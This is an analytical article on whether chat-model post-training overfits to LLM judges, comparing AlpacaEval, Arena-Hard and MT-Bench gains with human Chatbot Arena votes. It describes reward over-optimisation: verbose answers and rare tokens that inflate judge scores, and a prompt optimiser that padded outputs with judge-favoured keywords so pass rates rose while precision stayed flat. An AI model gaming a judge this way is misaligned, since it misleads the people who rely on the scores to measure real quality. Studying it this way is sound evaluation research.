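# Does post-training overfit to AI judges instead of human preference? The evidence

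## Judge-graded chat benchmarks and what overfitting to them means

Open-ended requests to a chat model, such as writing a cover letter or explaining inflation, have no answer key. To find out which of two models writes better cover letters, a developer can ask people, which is slow and expensive, or ask another language model, which is cheaper and has become routine since 2023. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) prompted to score an answer or choose the better of two. A judge-graded benchmark uses an LLM judge to score models on a fixed set of prompts. AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard are among the best known.

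Many developers also train their chat models on preferences supplied by an AI model. If one AI model picks the answers a chat model learns from, and another (or the same one) grades the result, the grade may rise simply because the chat model has learned AI judges' preferences. Critics say this explains much of the progress on these benchmarks. Others point to tuned models that also gained in blind votes by people.

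The case for AI judges rests on how often they agree with people. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 and 58 human experts, mostly graduate students, compare answers to the same questions. On first-turn answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human in 85% of cases, and two humans agreed with each other in 81%. With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. That is a good result for GPT-4, but the answers came from models that nobody had trained against its verdicts. This matters because, as Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, a feature such as answer length can predict human preference quite well at first, but less well once model builders start to optimise for the score.

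### Post-training, and where a judge comes in

A language model is first pretrained, which means it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. Post-training covers everything after that. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer collects requests with good answers and trains the model to reproduce the answers. Even a small dataset can make a large difference. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA on about 3,000 conversations, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10.

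The next step is to collect preference data. In the standard recipe, which *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes in detail, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each prompt and an annotator marks the better one. This produces a large set of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. Preference optimisation then trains the model to make the preferred answers more likely than the rejected ones.

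Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this straight from the file. Write π for the model in training and π₀ for a frozen copy of the starting model. For each pair, DPO minimises

−log σ( β · [ log( π(preferred) / π₀(preferred) ) − log( π(rejected) / π₀(rejected) ) ] )

where σ is the logistic function and β controls how tightly training holds the model to the frozen copy. The loss shrinks when the model has raised the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the copy, by more than it has raised that of the rejected answer.

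In reinforcement learning, the developer first fits a reward model, which learns from the preference file to give any answer a numerical score. The chat model then writes answers to fresh prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts the chat model towards the kinds of answer that scored well, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. A prompted LLM judge can also supply the reward instead of a reward model. Best-of-n sampling is a simpler method that leaves the chat model unchanged. It draws n answers to a request and returns the one with the highest reward. AlpacaFarm's default was n = 1,024.

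An AI judge can label the training pairs, supply the reward during training, or grade the finished model, and these roles easily overlap. AlpacaFarm prompted OpenAI models in 13 ways to imitate a pool of annotators, at $6 per 1,000 comparisons, about a fiftieth of the cost of human annotation. It used the same 13 annotators for the training labels and the evaluation, but flipped a quarter of the training verdicts at random to mimic human inconsistency. AlpacaFarm aimed to compare training methods cheaply and checked its ranking of them against human votes, so the overlap was defensible there. It is riskier as a general habit, because the chat model learns any quirk in the judge from the labels and then gets a higher grade for it.

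### What the benchmarks measure

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) lists the original settings of the main judge-graded benchmarks. The table shows them alongside Chatbot Arena, the public site where people vote between two models' answers.

| | Prompts | Who judges | Compared with | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 single requests | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, with length control |
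| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | GPT-4 | Nothing | Average mark from 1 to 10 |
| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 hard requests | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 (March 2023) | Win rate from five-level verdicts |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 hard requests, 250 creative ones | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | o3-mini (hard), Gemini 2.0 Flash (creative) | The same, with style control |
| Chatbot Arena | Whatever visitors type | Visitors | Another model | Arena score |

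AlpacaEval's 805 prompts come from five older public test sets and are mostly everyday requests, such as help with handwriting, toys for imaginative play, or the causes of the Great Depression. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo compares the candidate model's answer with a reference answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo, and gives a probability that the candidate's is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, so a model that matches the reference scores 50%. The headline figure is now usually the length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to remove the estimated effect of answer length.

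MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories, including writing, roleplay, maths and coding, and each question has a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and its follow-up asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. GPT-4 grades each of the 160 answers out of 10, and a model's score is the average. GPT-4 itself scored 8.99 in the original results, which left very little room for better models to score higher.

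*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard to get harder prompts and a wider spread of scores. The team started with 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena, dropped duplicates, non-English text and longer conversations, and sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo then checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge. The team discarded prompts with fewer than six of these qualities and topics whose prompts averaged fewer than five, then drew two prompts from each of 250 remaining topics. These 500 prompts are largely technical problems.

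The grading is more elaborate than AlpacaEval's. The judge first writes its own answer to the prompt, then gives one of five verdicts, from "A is much better" to "B is much better". It grades every pair twice, once in each order, because LLM judges tend to favour one position. That makes 1,000 judgments per model. A strong preference counts as three wins and a slight one as one, so a bad loss lowers a model's score more than a narrow loss. A statistical model turns the verdicts into a win rate against the reference.

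Version 2.0 keeps the same procedure but uses stronger reference models and adds 250 creative-writing requests. It also applies style control, which adjusts for answer length and formatting. Each reference model scores 50.0 by construction. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 scores 86.8 on the hard prompts and 92.4 on the creative ones.

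### Chatbot Arena and its scores

Chatbot Arena is the closest thing the field has to a large, ongoing poll of human preference. It grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and was later renamed LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. A visitor types any prompt and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can keep chatting before choosing a winner, calling it a draw or rejecting both answers (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site then reveals which models wrote the answers. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024, or roughly 8,000 per model.

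To turn votes into a ranking, the site fits a Bradley–Terry model, which gives every chat model one strength number and assumes that the chance of one beating another depends only on the difference between their numbers. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post that launched the site, had used the Elo system from chess, which updates ratings game by game. The operators soon switched because a chess player's skill changes over time and a fixed version of a chat model stays the same, so old votes deserve as much weight as new ones. They kept the chess scale, however. If one model's Arena score is d points above another's, its expected win rate is

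1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a tie counted as half a win. Equal scores give 50%. A lead of 10 points gives 51.4%, 50 points 57%, 100 points 64%, and 400 points 91%. The 400 is a historical accident: according to University at Buffalo's *CSE702, Spring 2024* (2024), Arpad Elo chose it so that a 200-point gap, the width of a "class" in American chess, would give odds of about three to one. Only differences carry meaning, since adding 500 to every score would change no prediction.

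In late 2023, for example, Arena reported a score of 1201 for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 1152 for the June version. Many users had complained that GPT-4 was getting worse. The 49-point gap means that people chose the older version 57% of the time, a noticeable but modest difference.

Arena votes have their own weaknesses. In the AlpacaEval work, Dubois and colleagues treat them as a "silver standard" because internet users may respond to the surface of an answer and miss factual errors that take effort to find. Each vote records which answer a user preferred, on a prompt the user chose and after as much reading as they felt like doing. That is mostly fine for testing whether judge scores track human preference, but it would be a poor test of whether an answer was true.

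### Overfitting to the judge, and what resembles it

Overfitting to the judge means gains in judge scores that come from features the judge rewards and people do not. Under the definitions in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, this is over-optimisation, though "overfitting" is the usual term. Lambert reserves "overfitting" for a model that memorises its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. In over-optimisation, the model truly improves on a proxy measure, but the proxy diverges from the goal because, in his words, "the metric itself was never quite right". His examples include verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well but help nobody, and rare tokens that happen to raise a reward model's output.

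It is still useful to reserve the term "overoptimisation" for the severe case, in which further training keeps raising the measured score but performance on the real goal stops improving or gets worse. A model can also overfit to a judge while still improving for people, but more slowly than its scores suggest.

A model can also score well on a judge-graded benchmark because it has trained on the test prompts. These prompts are public and fixed, and Lushtaku and colleagues point out that any such benchmark can leak into training data. A model that has practised on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts will do well on them, and people who read its answers would probably agree that they are good. Its advantage disappears on new prompts, whoever grades the answers. A model that has overfitted to the judge keeps its advantage on new prompts when the same judge grades the answers, but the advantage shrinks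 when people grade them.

Judge scores also contain random error. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran GPT-4.1 as judge three times on the same 500 Arena-Hard v2.0 prompts, with the same two sets of answers, identical instructions and the randomness setting at zero. The overall scores were 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5, but 21.2% of prompts changed between win, tie and loss from one run to the next. These changes mostly cancelled out because similar numbers went in each direction (56 towards one model and 49 towards the other between the first two runs). A gain of one point on Arena-Hard may therefore be noise, but a gain of twenty is not. Random error matters more when a developer scores dozens of versions of a model and publishes the best, because picking the highest score favours lucky ones. Running the judge again would expose that luck, but not a consistent bias in the judge, which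 would recur in every run.

Yorke's data also give some evidence that AI judges differ in which responses they favor. Replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge moved the overall score by only 0.18 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts, 19 percentage points more than rerunning GPT-4.1 did. Some of the extra disagreement may come from one judge being more accurate than the other, or from the different software they ran on. Still, a model tuned on one judge's verdicts could learn preferences specific to that judge.

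Judges can also favour models from their own family. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and that Anthropic's Claude v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. However, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, some judges also favoured other companies' models, and the study was too small to establish whether judges favour their own answers. When Arena tried Claude 3 Opus as the Arena-Hard judge, scores for the Claude family generally rose, though the judge still ranked a version of GPT-4 Turbo above itself. This bias can raise the score of a model that was never tuned on judge preferences, so it needs to be treated separately from overfitting. The two can overlap in practice, since a chat model trained on GPT-4's choices may come to write like GPT-4.

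### How much shortfall to expect: picking the best of 16

Some gap between judge scores and human preference is unavoidable, and a small model of the situation shows how large it can be before anything has gone wrong. Suppose that every answer has a human value, meaning how much people like it, and that the judge's score is

judge score = human value + judge-only taste

In this example, the two parts are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1. We draw 16 answers and keep the one with the highest judge score.

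The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77. The judge score has variance 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41, and the winning answer's judge score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. Human value and the judge's private tastes have equal variance, so each contributes half of that, and people get a gain of about 1.25. More generally, the share of the gain that people get is the variance of human value divided by the variance of the judge score, so people would get a larger share from a judge with weaker private tastes.

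The judge's pick is much better than a random one. If people had picked the answer, human value would have risen by 1.77, and the judge's pick achieved about 70% of that gain. But the judge's score is a poor measure of the improvement, because the same score was used both to select the answer and to grade it.

Harder selection doesn't lower human value in this model either. With 1,024 answers instead of 16, the winner's judge score averages about 4.6 and its human value about 2.3. Both keep rising as the number of answers grows, and human value stays at half the judge score. So people confirming only half of a judge-measured gain is compatible with training that is improving answers and has not yet reached the point where more of it makes them worse.

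Human value falls only if the assumptions change. For example, the judge might strongly reward a rare feature that people don't value. Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains a trick, perhaps a certain phrase, that adds 20 points to the judge score and is worth nothing to people. Among 16 answers, the trick almost never appears. Among 100, it appears about 10% of the time, and the winner's human value still averages about 1.6. Among 1,000, it appears more often than not, and an answer containing it wins whenever it does. Going from 100 to 1,000 answers therefore produces overoptimisation, in which selecting harder on a measure yields less of what it stood for. The average judge score jumps from about 5 to nearly 15, while average human value drops from 1.6 to about 1.0.

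Even then, people would like the winner better than a random answer. The winner can be worse than a random answer only if the trick itself makes answers worse for people. If the trick also lowers human value by 3 points, because it pads the answer or flatters the reader, the winner among 1,000 averages about −0.9, which is worse than a random answer.

Best-of-n can only choose among answers that the starting model already writes. Training is riskier here because it changes what the model writes, so an answer that was once a one-in-a-million accident can become the normal output. The penalty for drifting from the starting model exists largely to prevent this. The arithmetic cannot show whether real judges can be fooled by tricks of this kind, or whether ordinary amounts of post-training find them, so both questions have to be tested empirically.

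### Measuring how much of a gain people confirm

The natural test is to score the tuned model and the starting model (the model before the post-training in question) with the judge, have people compare the two as well, and measure how much of the judge-measured gain people confirm. The starting model is the right baseline because using it holds most other things constant. If the judge already favoured that family of models, it favoured the starting model too, so a fixed bias largely cancels out of the difference. That bias would not reliably cancel in a comparison with another company's model.

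Inverting the Arena formula puts the two gains on the same scale by converting a win rate w into a score difference of 400 × log₁₀(w / (1 − w)). Suppose tuning lifts a model's AlpacaEval win rate from 20% to 40%. The model goes from 241 points behind the reference model to 70 points behind, a gain of about 170. If its Arena score rises by 60 over the same step, human voters have confirmed about a third of that gain.

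These fractions are rough estimates. Arena visitors' prompts differ from AlpacaEval's, so a model that improved mainly at everyday advice could show a shortfall even if the judge were unbiased. Arena-Hard counts a strong preference as three wins, which stretches its scale. With about 8,000 votes for each model, the difference between two Arena scores is also uncertain by roughly 10 points either way.

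Three outcomes are possible when tuning raises a model's judge score, and people arguing about AI judges often confuse them. Human raters may confirm part of the gain, as in the 16-answer example, which means the judge exaggerated a real improvement. They may see no gain, which means the whole rise in score came from things they don't care about. Or they may find the tuned model worse than the original. Only this last outcome means that tuning did harm, and it takes the most evidence to establish because the drop in human preference must be larger than the error in the votes. A user's disappointment with a high-scoring model is consistent with all three.

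## Practitioners' reports of high scores and disappointing models

Nathan Lambert was training open chat models at the Allen Institute for AI when he published *How RLHF works, part 2* on his blog, Interconnects, in spring 2024. He wrote that developers were using preference optimisation mostly to raise scores on AlpacaEval and similar benchmarks, while scores on Chatbot Arena failed to rise in proportion. He thought many teams had taken this much too far and published scores that were "obviously meaningless".

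### Lambert's argument

Lambert wrote that DPO, when done well, makes a model easier to work with and more enjoyable, and often slightly raises its MT-Bench or AlpacaEval score. He cited Starling Beta, which moved up ten places in Arena, as an example of good tuning. He also defended style as something people value, and credited the high Arena scores of Meta's Llama 3 chat models to their more entertaining personality. But he wrote that when developers run the same methods in feedback loops or on too much data, judge scores keep rising while the model gets worse at other things.

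Lambert's explanation starts with the training data. In most popular preference datasets of the time, a model such as GPT-4 had picked the winning answers. GPT-4 favours long answers and answers that resemble its own, so the preferred answers mostly came from OpenAI models or read as if they had. The rejected answers often came from weaker open models such as Alpaca and Vicuna. Training on these pairs makes a model more likely to produce GPT-4-like text, which GPT-4 then grades. Lambert doubted that the penalty for drifting from the starting model would prevent this, because a model has enough parameters to change substantially while staying close to the original on the text where the penalty applies.

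Lambert had raised the same worry about his own team's work in late 2023, in Interconnects' *RLHF progress*. The team's Tulu 2 and a rival model, Zephyr, were both trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers rated by GPT-4, and then evaluated with GPT-4. He suggested that this might be a form of test contamination. Tulu 2's AlpacaEval win rate rose by 5 points in the first pass through the data and 4 in the second, and he could not tell whether such small gains from a biased grader reflected the changes his team wanted. He added that users of both models seemed happy.

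The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't imply that people will see no gain. Lambert wrote that this kind of training gives models traits that people like more. If GPT-4's style is partly what people enjoy, copying it should produce a real improvement, though a smaller one than GPT-4's scores suggest.

### The four models he named

Lambert's examples were two research papers and two company releases. In *Direct Nash Optimization*, Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tuned a 7-billion-parameter model at Microsoft. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tuned Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The data company Snorkel AI and the start-up Contextual AI each released a tuned version of Mistral 7B. All four teams trained their models in repeated rounds or passes and reported AlpacaEval 2 scores.

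| | Who chose the training answers | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Scored above | Ratings by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct Nash Optimization, 7B | GPT-4 Turbo | 33.1% (length-controlled) | GPT-4 (June 2023), Mistral Large | None reported |
| Self-Rewarding, 70B | The model itself | 20.4% | GPT-4 (June 2023), Claude 2, Gemini Pro | A small test against the fine-tuned baseline |
| Snorkel, 7B | A small reward model | 30.2%, or 34.9% with best-of-16 | With best-of-16, every listed model except GPT-4 Turbo | None reported |
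| Contextual, 7B | The same reward model | 33.2% | No comparison in its listing | None in its listing |

Direct Nash Optimization fits Lambert's explanation best. In each round, the model wrote five answers to a prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo scored them on a six-point scale alongside an answer of its own. Each training pair combined a preferred answer that scored 5 or 6 with a rejected answer that scored clearly lower. The model trained on these pairs with a DPO-style loss, and the next round started from the resulting model. GPT-4 Turbo, which wrote some of the training answers and scored all of them, also wrote the baseline answers on AlpacaEval and judged the model's answers against them.

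Over six rounds and about 600,000 prompts, the length-controlled win rate rose from 10.8% to 33.1%, a gain of about 245 points on the Arena scale. With a gain that size, people would prefer the tuned model to the starting model about 80% of the time if they fully agreed with the judge, but Rosset and colleagues don't report a human vote between the two models.

They report MT-Bench scores, which barely moved, from 6.88 to 6.97. Giving the starting model two more passes of supervised fine-tuning instead produced 7.13. The authors trust AlpacaEval more because it has ten times as many prompts, which is reasonable because a test with only 80 questions is noisy. But 6.97 is well below GPT-4's 8.99, so a second GPT-4-graded test gives little support to the claim that this model matched GPT-4.

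*Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), a later replication, rebuilt the method with OpenAI's GPT-4o as teacher, annotator and judge. The length-controlled win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model against GPT-4o rose from 31.7% to 45.3%, above the 70-billion-parameter version's 41.4%. When the larger Llama, rather than GPT-4o, chose the training answers, the small model reached 40.1%, a gain 62% as large. GPT-4o may have supplied better labels, or the small model may have scored higher because it had learned GPT-4o's preferences. Tsai and colleagues point out that the experiment cannot separate these two explanations, and they ran no study with people.

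They also tuned a Mistral 7B model. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 6.8% to 18.4%, while its average answer grew more than fivefold to 7,506 characters, or over 1,000 words. Nobody asked readers whether they wanted answers this long, but it is hard to believe they did, since the benchmark consists mostly of everyday requests.

Lambert's explanation fits Self-Rewarding Language Models less well, because GPT-4 chose none of its training preferences. Llama 2 wrote four answers to each prompt, scored them out of five, and was trained with DPO on the best and worst. The win rate in the table is not adjusted for length, and the average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters between the first and last versions. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that length may have helped the win rate. In their own blind ratings, later versions did increasingly well against a baseline with only supervised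 fine-tuning. These ratings are some evidence of a real improvement, but they do not show that people would have preferred the model to GPT-4.

Snorkel used PairRM, a small reward model, to rank five answers to each prompt, then trained on the top and bottom ones. It also let PairRM pick the best of 16 answers at test time, which added almost five points to its AlpacaEval score. In Snorkel AI's *How Snorkel topped the AlpacaEval leaderboard (and why we’re not there anymore)* (2024), one of its engineers explained that PairRM and the AlpacaEval judge both favoured long answers, which had pushed the model to write more. Snorkel asked for a length adjustment, and when AlpacaEval introduced one, the score fell from 34.9 to 30.0. Different models used for training and grading can evidently share a bias, though correcting for length removed only a small part of the score.

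Contextual trained with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels on individual responses and doesn't need pairs. According to Featherless AI's *Contextual KTO Mistral PairRM* (2024), a listing on a model-hosting site, Contextual made three passes over Snorkel's dataset, and its model scored 33.23. The two companies' models therefore share a starting model, a dataset and a reward model, so they are closer to one example than two.

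Lambert disbelieved such scores mainly because he thought no amount of tuning could make a 7-billion-parameter model of the time beat GPT-4. His *Beyond “Just Style”*, a later appendix to his textbook, narrows this to beating GPT-4 "across comprehensive benchmarks", and describes the models as tuned to narrow test sets and disappointing in real use next to the larger models they were said to beat. He was probably right, but a small model can improve a great deal and still trail GPT-4. People might also have preferred the small model's advice on handwriting while finding GPT-4 far better at anything difficult. Some of the disappointment may come from reading "beats GPT-4 on AlpacaEval" as "beats GPT-4", which would be a mistake even with human judges.

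### A high score and a "yappy" model

Lambert was just as critical of his own team's models. Their paper *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) compared the two training methods on the same preference data. Lambert reported on Interconnects that switching from DPO to PPO raised a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's average score on the team's evaluation suite by 1.2 points. The PPO models also scored highly on length-controlled AlpacaEval, but he found them "extremely yappy" and a little unhinged, and called them a great example of why nobody should trust AlpacaEval scores blindly.

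Lambert's complaint carries more weight than one about a competitor's models would, because he had good reason to like these. It also shows that a long-winded model can score well even after AlpacaEval's length correction. But he knew which models he was using, and he didn't say how they compared with the same models before PPO. He likened them to "models of previous generations", and Llama 2 was already a previous generation by then, so the models may have been chatty before PPO.

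Some developers have since acted on this kind of suspicion. According to Lambert's appendix, the makers of Olmo 3, a later open model, passed over the versions with the highest judge-graded chat scores and chose one that did better at maths, coding and reasoning.

### An optimiser that learned the judge's wording

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, September 2026), an engineering report, describes a similar problem in more detail. Wahi ran systems in which one language model repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the versions that scored best. This was prompt optimisation rather than post-training, because it changed the model's instructions but not its weights. Much as in post-training, though, an automatic process keeps whatever raises the score.

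One of these systems reviewed contracts for clauses that broke company policy and explained each problem. An LLM judge checked whether each explanation matched a human reviewer's. The judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimiser added an instruction to open every explanation with a stock passage full of them. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the system's precision at finding bad clauses did not change.

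Wahi's report is more informative than a bare impression because the stable precision figure is a before-and-after check that didn't depend on how the judge scored wording. The whole gain appears to have come from fitting the judge. However, Wahi doesn't give the precision figures, and the contract-policy test sets had fewer than 20 cases each.

Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rated code from 1 to 5 by tuning its instructions on 15 code directories that senior engineers had scored. The judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of those directories, but on only 51.9% of the full set of 54. If it still matched 12 of the original 15, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. This is overfitting to the tuning examples in Lambert's strict sense.

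People had scored only the original 15 directories, and another AI model, calibrated against the engineers, had labelled the other 39. Some of the drop may therefore reflect errors in that model's labels. The results also come from single runs by one author, using one family of models on systems that outsiders cannot inspect.

### What such reports can establish

These reports show that a model can score highly with an AI judge even when its own maker finds it annoying, and they offer a specific explanation. They cannot show how common the problem is. Lambert picked his examples because their scores looked too good to be true, and such models are likely to be the ones the judge has overrated most, like the winner in the best-of-16 example. A large leaderboard would contain four striking cases even if judges typically inflated scores only slightly.

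Expectations also affect how people judge a model. Someone who has read that a small model outscores GPT-4 will compare it with GPT-4, and may be disappointed even if it is much better than the model it was tuned from. A blind comparison with the starting model would remove both problems. Among the four examples, only the self-rewarding work reports one, and its authors were the raters.

Lambert's central claim, that judge scores rose faster than Arena scores, is easy to test if both the starting and the tuned model have enough Arena votes. To test his explanation, a developer could train the same model twice, once on GPT-4's choices and once on people's, then have both people and GPT-4 compare the two models. If Lambert is right, GPT-4 should overrate the model trained on its own choices. A cheaper version would use an AI judge from another company, which Tsai and colleagues list among the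 most important missing checks. The claim that heavy tuning damages maths and coding can be tested using only questions with known answers.

Poor performance in real use is harder to measure. Lambert observed that few people kept using the models from these papers, and download counts could confirm that. But people also abandon a model because a better one has come out or because it is awkward to run. Researchers could measure whether a model is "yappy" by showing readers pairs of unlabelled answers and asking which one rambles. They could not test whether a score is "obviously meaningless", because Lambert never said how large a gap between judge and human gains would make it so.

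His defence of DPO "when done right" has a similar problem. If tuning counts as done right only when people like the result, no disappointing model can count against the claim. To test it, someone would have to specify the good recipes in advance, including the number of training rounds and the source of the preferences, and then check whether people prefer the resulting models.

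## Released models with both judge scores and human votes

Lambert's main claim was that tuning raised judge scores faster than it raised Arena scores. Checking this requires human votes on both the tuned model and its starting model, which few releases have. Three of the best documented are Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct (Nemotron-70B), from the chip maker NVIDIA; Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO, from researchers at Princeton and the University of Virginia; and Starling-LM-7B-beta (Starling Beta), from the start-up Nexusflow. Voters preferred each to its starting model, by 20 to 27 Arena points. For the two with AlpacaEval 2 scores, the gain measured by the AI judge was nearly seven times as large as the gain measured by human votes.

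### Nemotron-70B: a forecast and a vote

NVIDIA started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already tuned for chat. According to NVIDIA's model card, people labelled the roughly 21,000 answers in the preference dataset. NVIDIA fitted a reward model to such labels, then used it to train the chat model with REINFORCE, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. On 1 October 2024, the resulting model ranked first on Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

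Later that month, in the discussion thread *Metrics compared to 3.1-70b Instruct by Meta*, NVIDIA replied to a user, ID0M, who had asked whether Meta's original was better. NVIDIA wrote that it expected no gains in maths or coding. Based on the judge-graded benchmarks, it did expect that people "may prefer responses from this model more", and it was testing this on Chatbot Arena. Few developers predict how they will do on a test they don't control, but this prediction was easy to meet because any lead would have counted.

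On 24 October the model had an Arena score of 1267 ± 7 and ranked ninth, or 26th with style control. To see what the tuning contributed, we also need the starting model's score. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, hosts a copy of Arena's table for 21 March 2025 that includes both models. The table below shows those scores alongside the judge scores from NVIDIA's card.

| | AlpacaEval 2 (length-controlled) | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench (GPT-4 Turbo as judge) | Arena score |
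|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-70B | 57.6% | 85.0 | 8.98 | 1268 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (starting model) | 38.1% | 55.7 | 8.22 | 1248 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 39.3% | 69.3 | 8.49 | 1268 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 52.4% | 79.2 | 8.81 | 1268 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 57.5% | 79.3 | 8.74 | 1285 |

Voters put Nemotron-70B 20 points ahead of its starting model, with an error of 7 or 8 points either way. NVIDIA's forecast was right, but the lead is small, and people would choose the tuned model about 53% of the time. The AlpacaEval win rates imply a gain of 138 points, which would mean people chose it 69% of the time. The gain among voters is about 15% of that implied gain. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because even at the favourable ends of both error ranges the share is only about a quarter. Arena-Hard implies a gain of 262 points, though the triple weight it gives to strong preferences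 inflates that figure.

Human voters rated Nemotron-70B level with Llama 3.1 405B, which belongs to the same family as Nemotron-70B's starting model and has nearly six times as many parameters. But Nemotron-70B scored far higher on both AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard.

Lambert's explanation doesn't fit this case well, because people, not GPT-4, labelled the preference data. But a reward model trained on human labels makes errors, and GPT-4 may make some of the same ones, just as PairRM and the AlpacaEval judge both scored long answers higher. Nemotron-70B's answers on MT-Bench were 27% longer than the starting model's. Choosing among training runs by judge score would also select for whatever the judge scores highly, regardless of who labelled the preference data.

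Voters' preferences seem to depend partly on style too. In the March 2025 Arena table, Nemotron-70B ranked 21 places above its starting model without style control, which LMSYS (2024) added to Arena, and 5 places above it with style control.

### Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO: what a 72.4% win rate implies

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, proposed a simpler alternative to DPO that needs no frozen copy of the starting model. For each pair of answers, SimPO minimises

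−log σ( β · log π(preferred) / length(preferred) − β · log π(rejected) / length(rejected) − γ )

where length is counted in tokens (words or pieces of words) and γ is a margin by which the preferred answer has to win. Dividing by length gives the average log-probability per token. Without the division, a long answer starts at a disadvantage, because every extra token lowers its total probability, and training has to inflate the probability of long text to compensate. When Meng and colleagues removed the division, the model wrote long, repetitive answers.

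Meng, Xia and Chen's strongest model started from Google's Gemma-2-9B-it. A reward model called ArmoRM ranked answers to UltraFeedback prompts, and training on the resulting preferences took about 100 minutes on eight GPUs, according to the *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*. The length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate rose from 51.1% to 72.4%, and the Arena-Hard score from 40.8 to 59.1. Answers on AlpacaEval became 17% longer, compared with 28% longer after DPO training from the same starting model. As of 16 September 2024, human votes on Arena placed the model 25th overall, compared with 36th for the starting model, and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

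AlpacaEval's reference model is the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. A 72.4% win rate against it implies a lead of

400 × log₁₀(0.724 / 0.276) ≈ 168 points

In the March 2025 Arena table, the SimPO model has 1216 points, 34 fewer than GPT-4 Turbo's 1250. The judge's scores implied that it would be 168 points ahead, so the judge overrated it by 202 points.

Only part of that error came from tuning. The starting model's 51.1% on AlpacaEval implies a lead of 8 points over GPT-4 Turbo, but its Arena score of 1192 was 58 points behind. AlpacaEval had therefore overrated Gemma by 66 points before Meng and colleagues tuned it, and tuning added the other 136. Tuning raised the model's rating by 160 points with the judge and by 24 points, give or take about 6, with human voters. The voters' gain was 15% of the judge's, almost exactly the same share as for Nemotron-70B.

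Arena-Hard was much more accurate about the SimPO model's final score than about its gain from tuning. The benchmark compares models with the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which voters rated at 1186 points. They rated the SimPO model 30 points higher, which implies a human win rate of 54%, not far from the judge's 59.1%. But voters also rated the starting model slightly above that GPT-4, while the judge gave it a win rate of only 40.8%. Because the judge underrated the starting model and somewhat overrated the tuned one, its scores implied a gain of 129 points, more than five times the voters' gain.

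Some of the difference between 160 and 24 points could come from the prompts. If SimPO improved everyday advice but not coding, the gain would be smaller on Arena's broader mix of prompts. Human votes on AlpacaEval's prompts would show how much of the difference comes from them.

Ties also shrink Arena gaps, but not nearly enough to explain the difference from AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval implies that people would choose the SimPO model over its starting model 72% of the time, while the Arena scores imply 53%. Ties would have to make up more than four-fifths of the votes to produce that difference. Random votes from careless voters have the same effect as ties and would have to be just as common.

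### Starling Beta and its predecessor

Starling Beta's training was closer to the kind that worried Lambert, although he cited the model as an example of tuning done well. Zhu, Frick and colleagues (*Starling-LM-7B-beta*) started from OpenChat-3.5-0106, a 7-billion-parameter model from another organisation. They tuned it with PPO on AI feedback instead of human feedback, using a 34-billion-parameter reward model and Nectar, a dataset of ranked answers.

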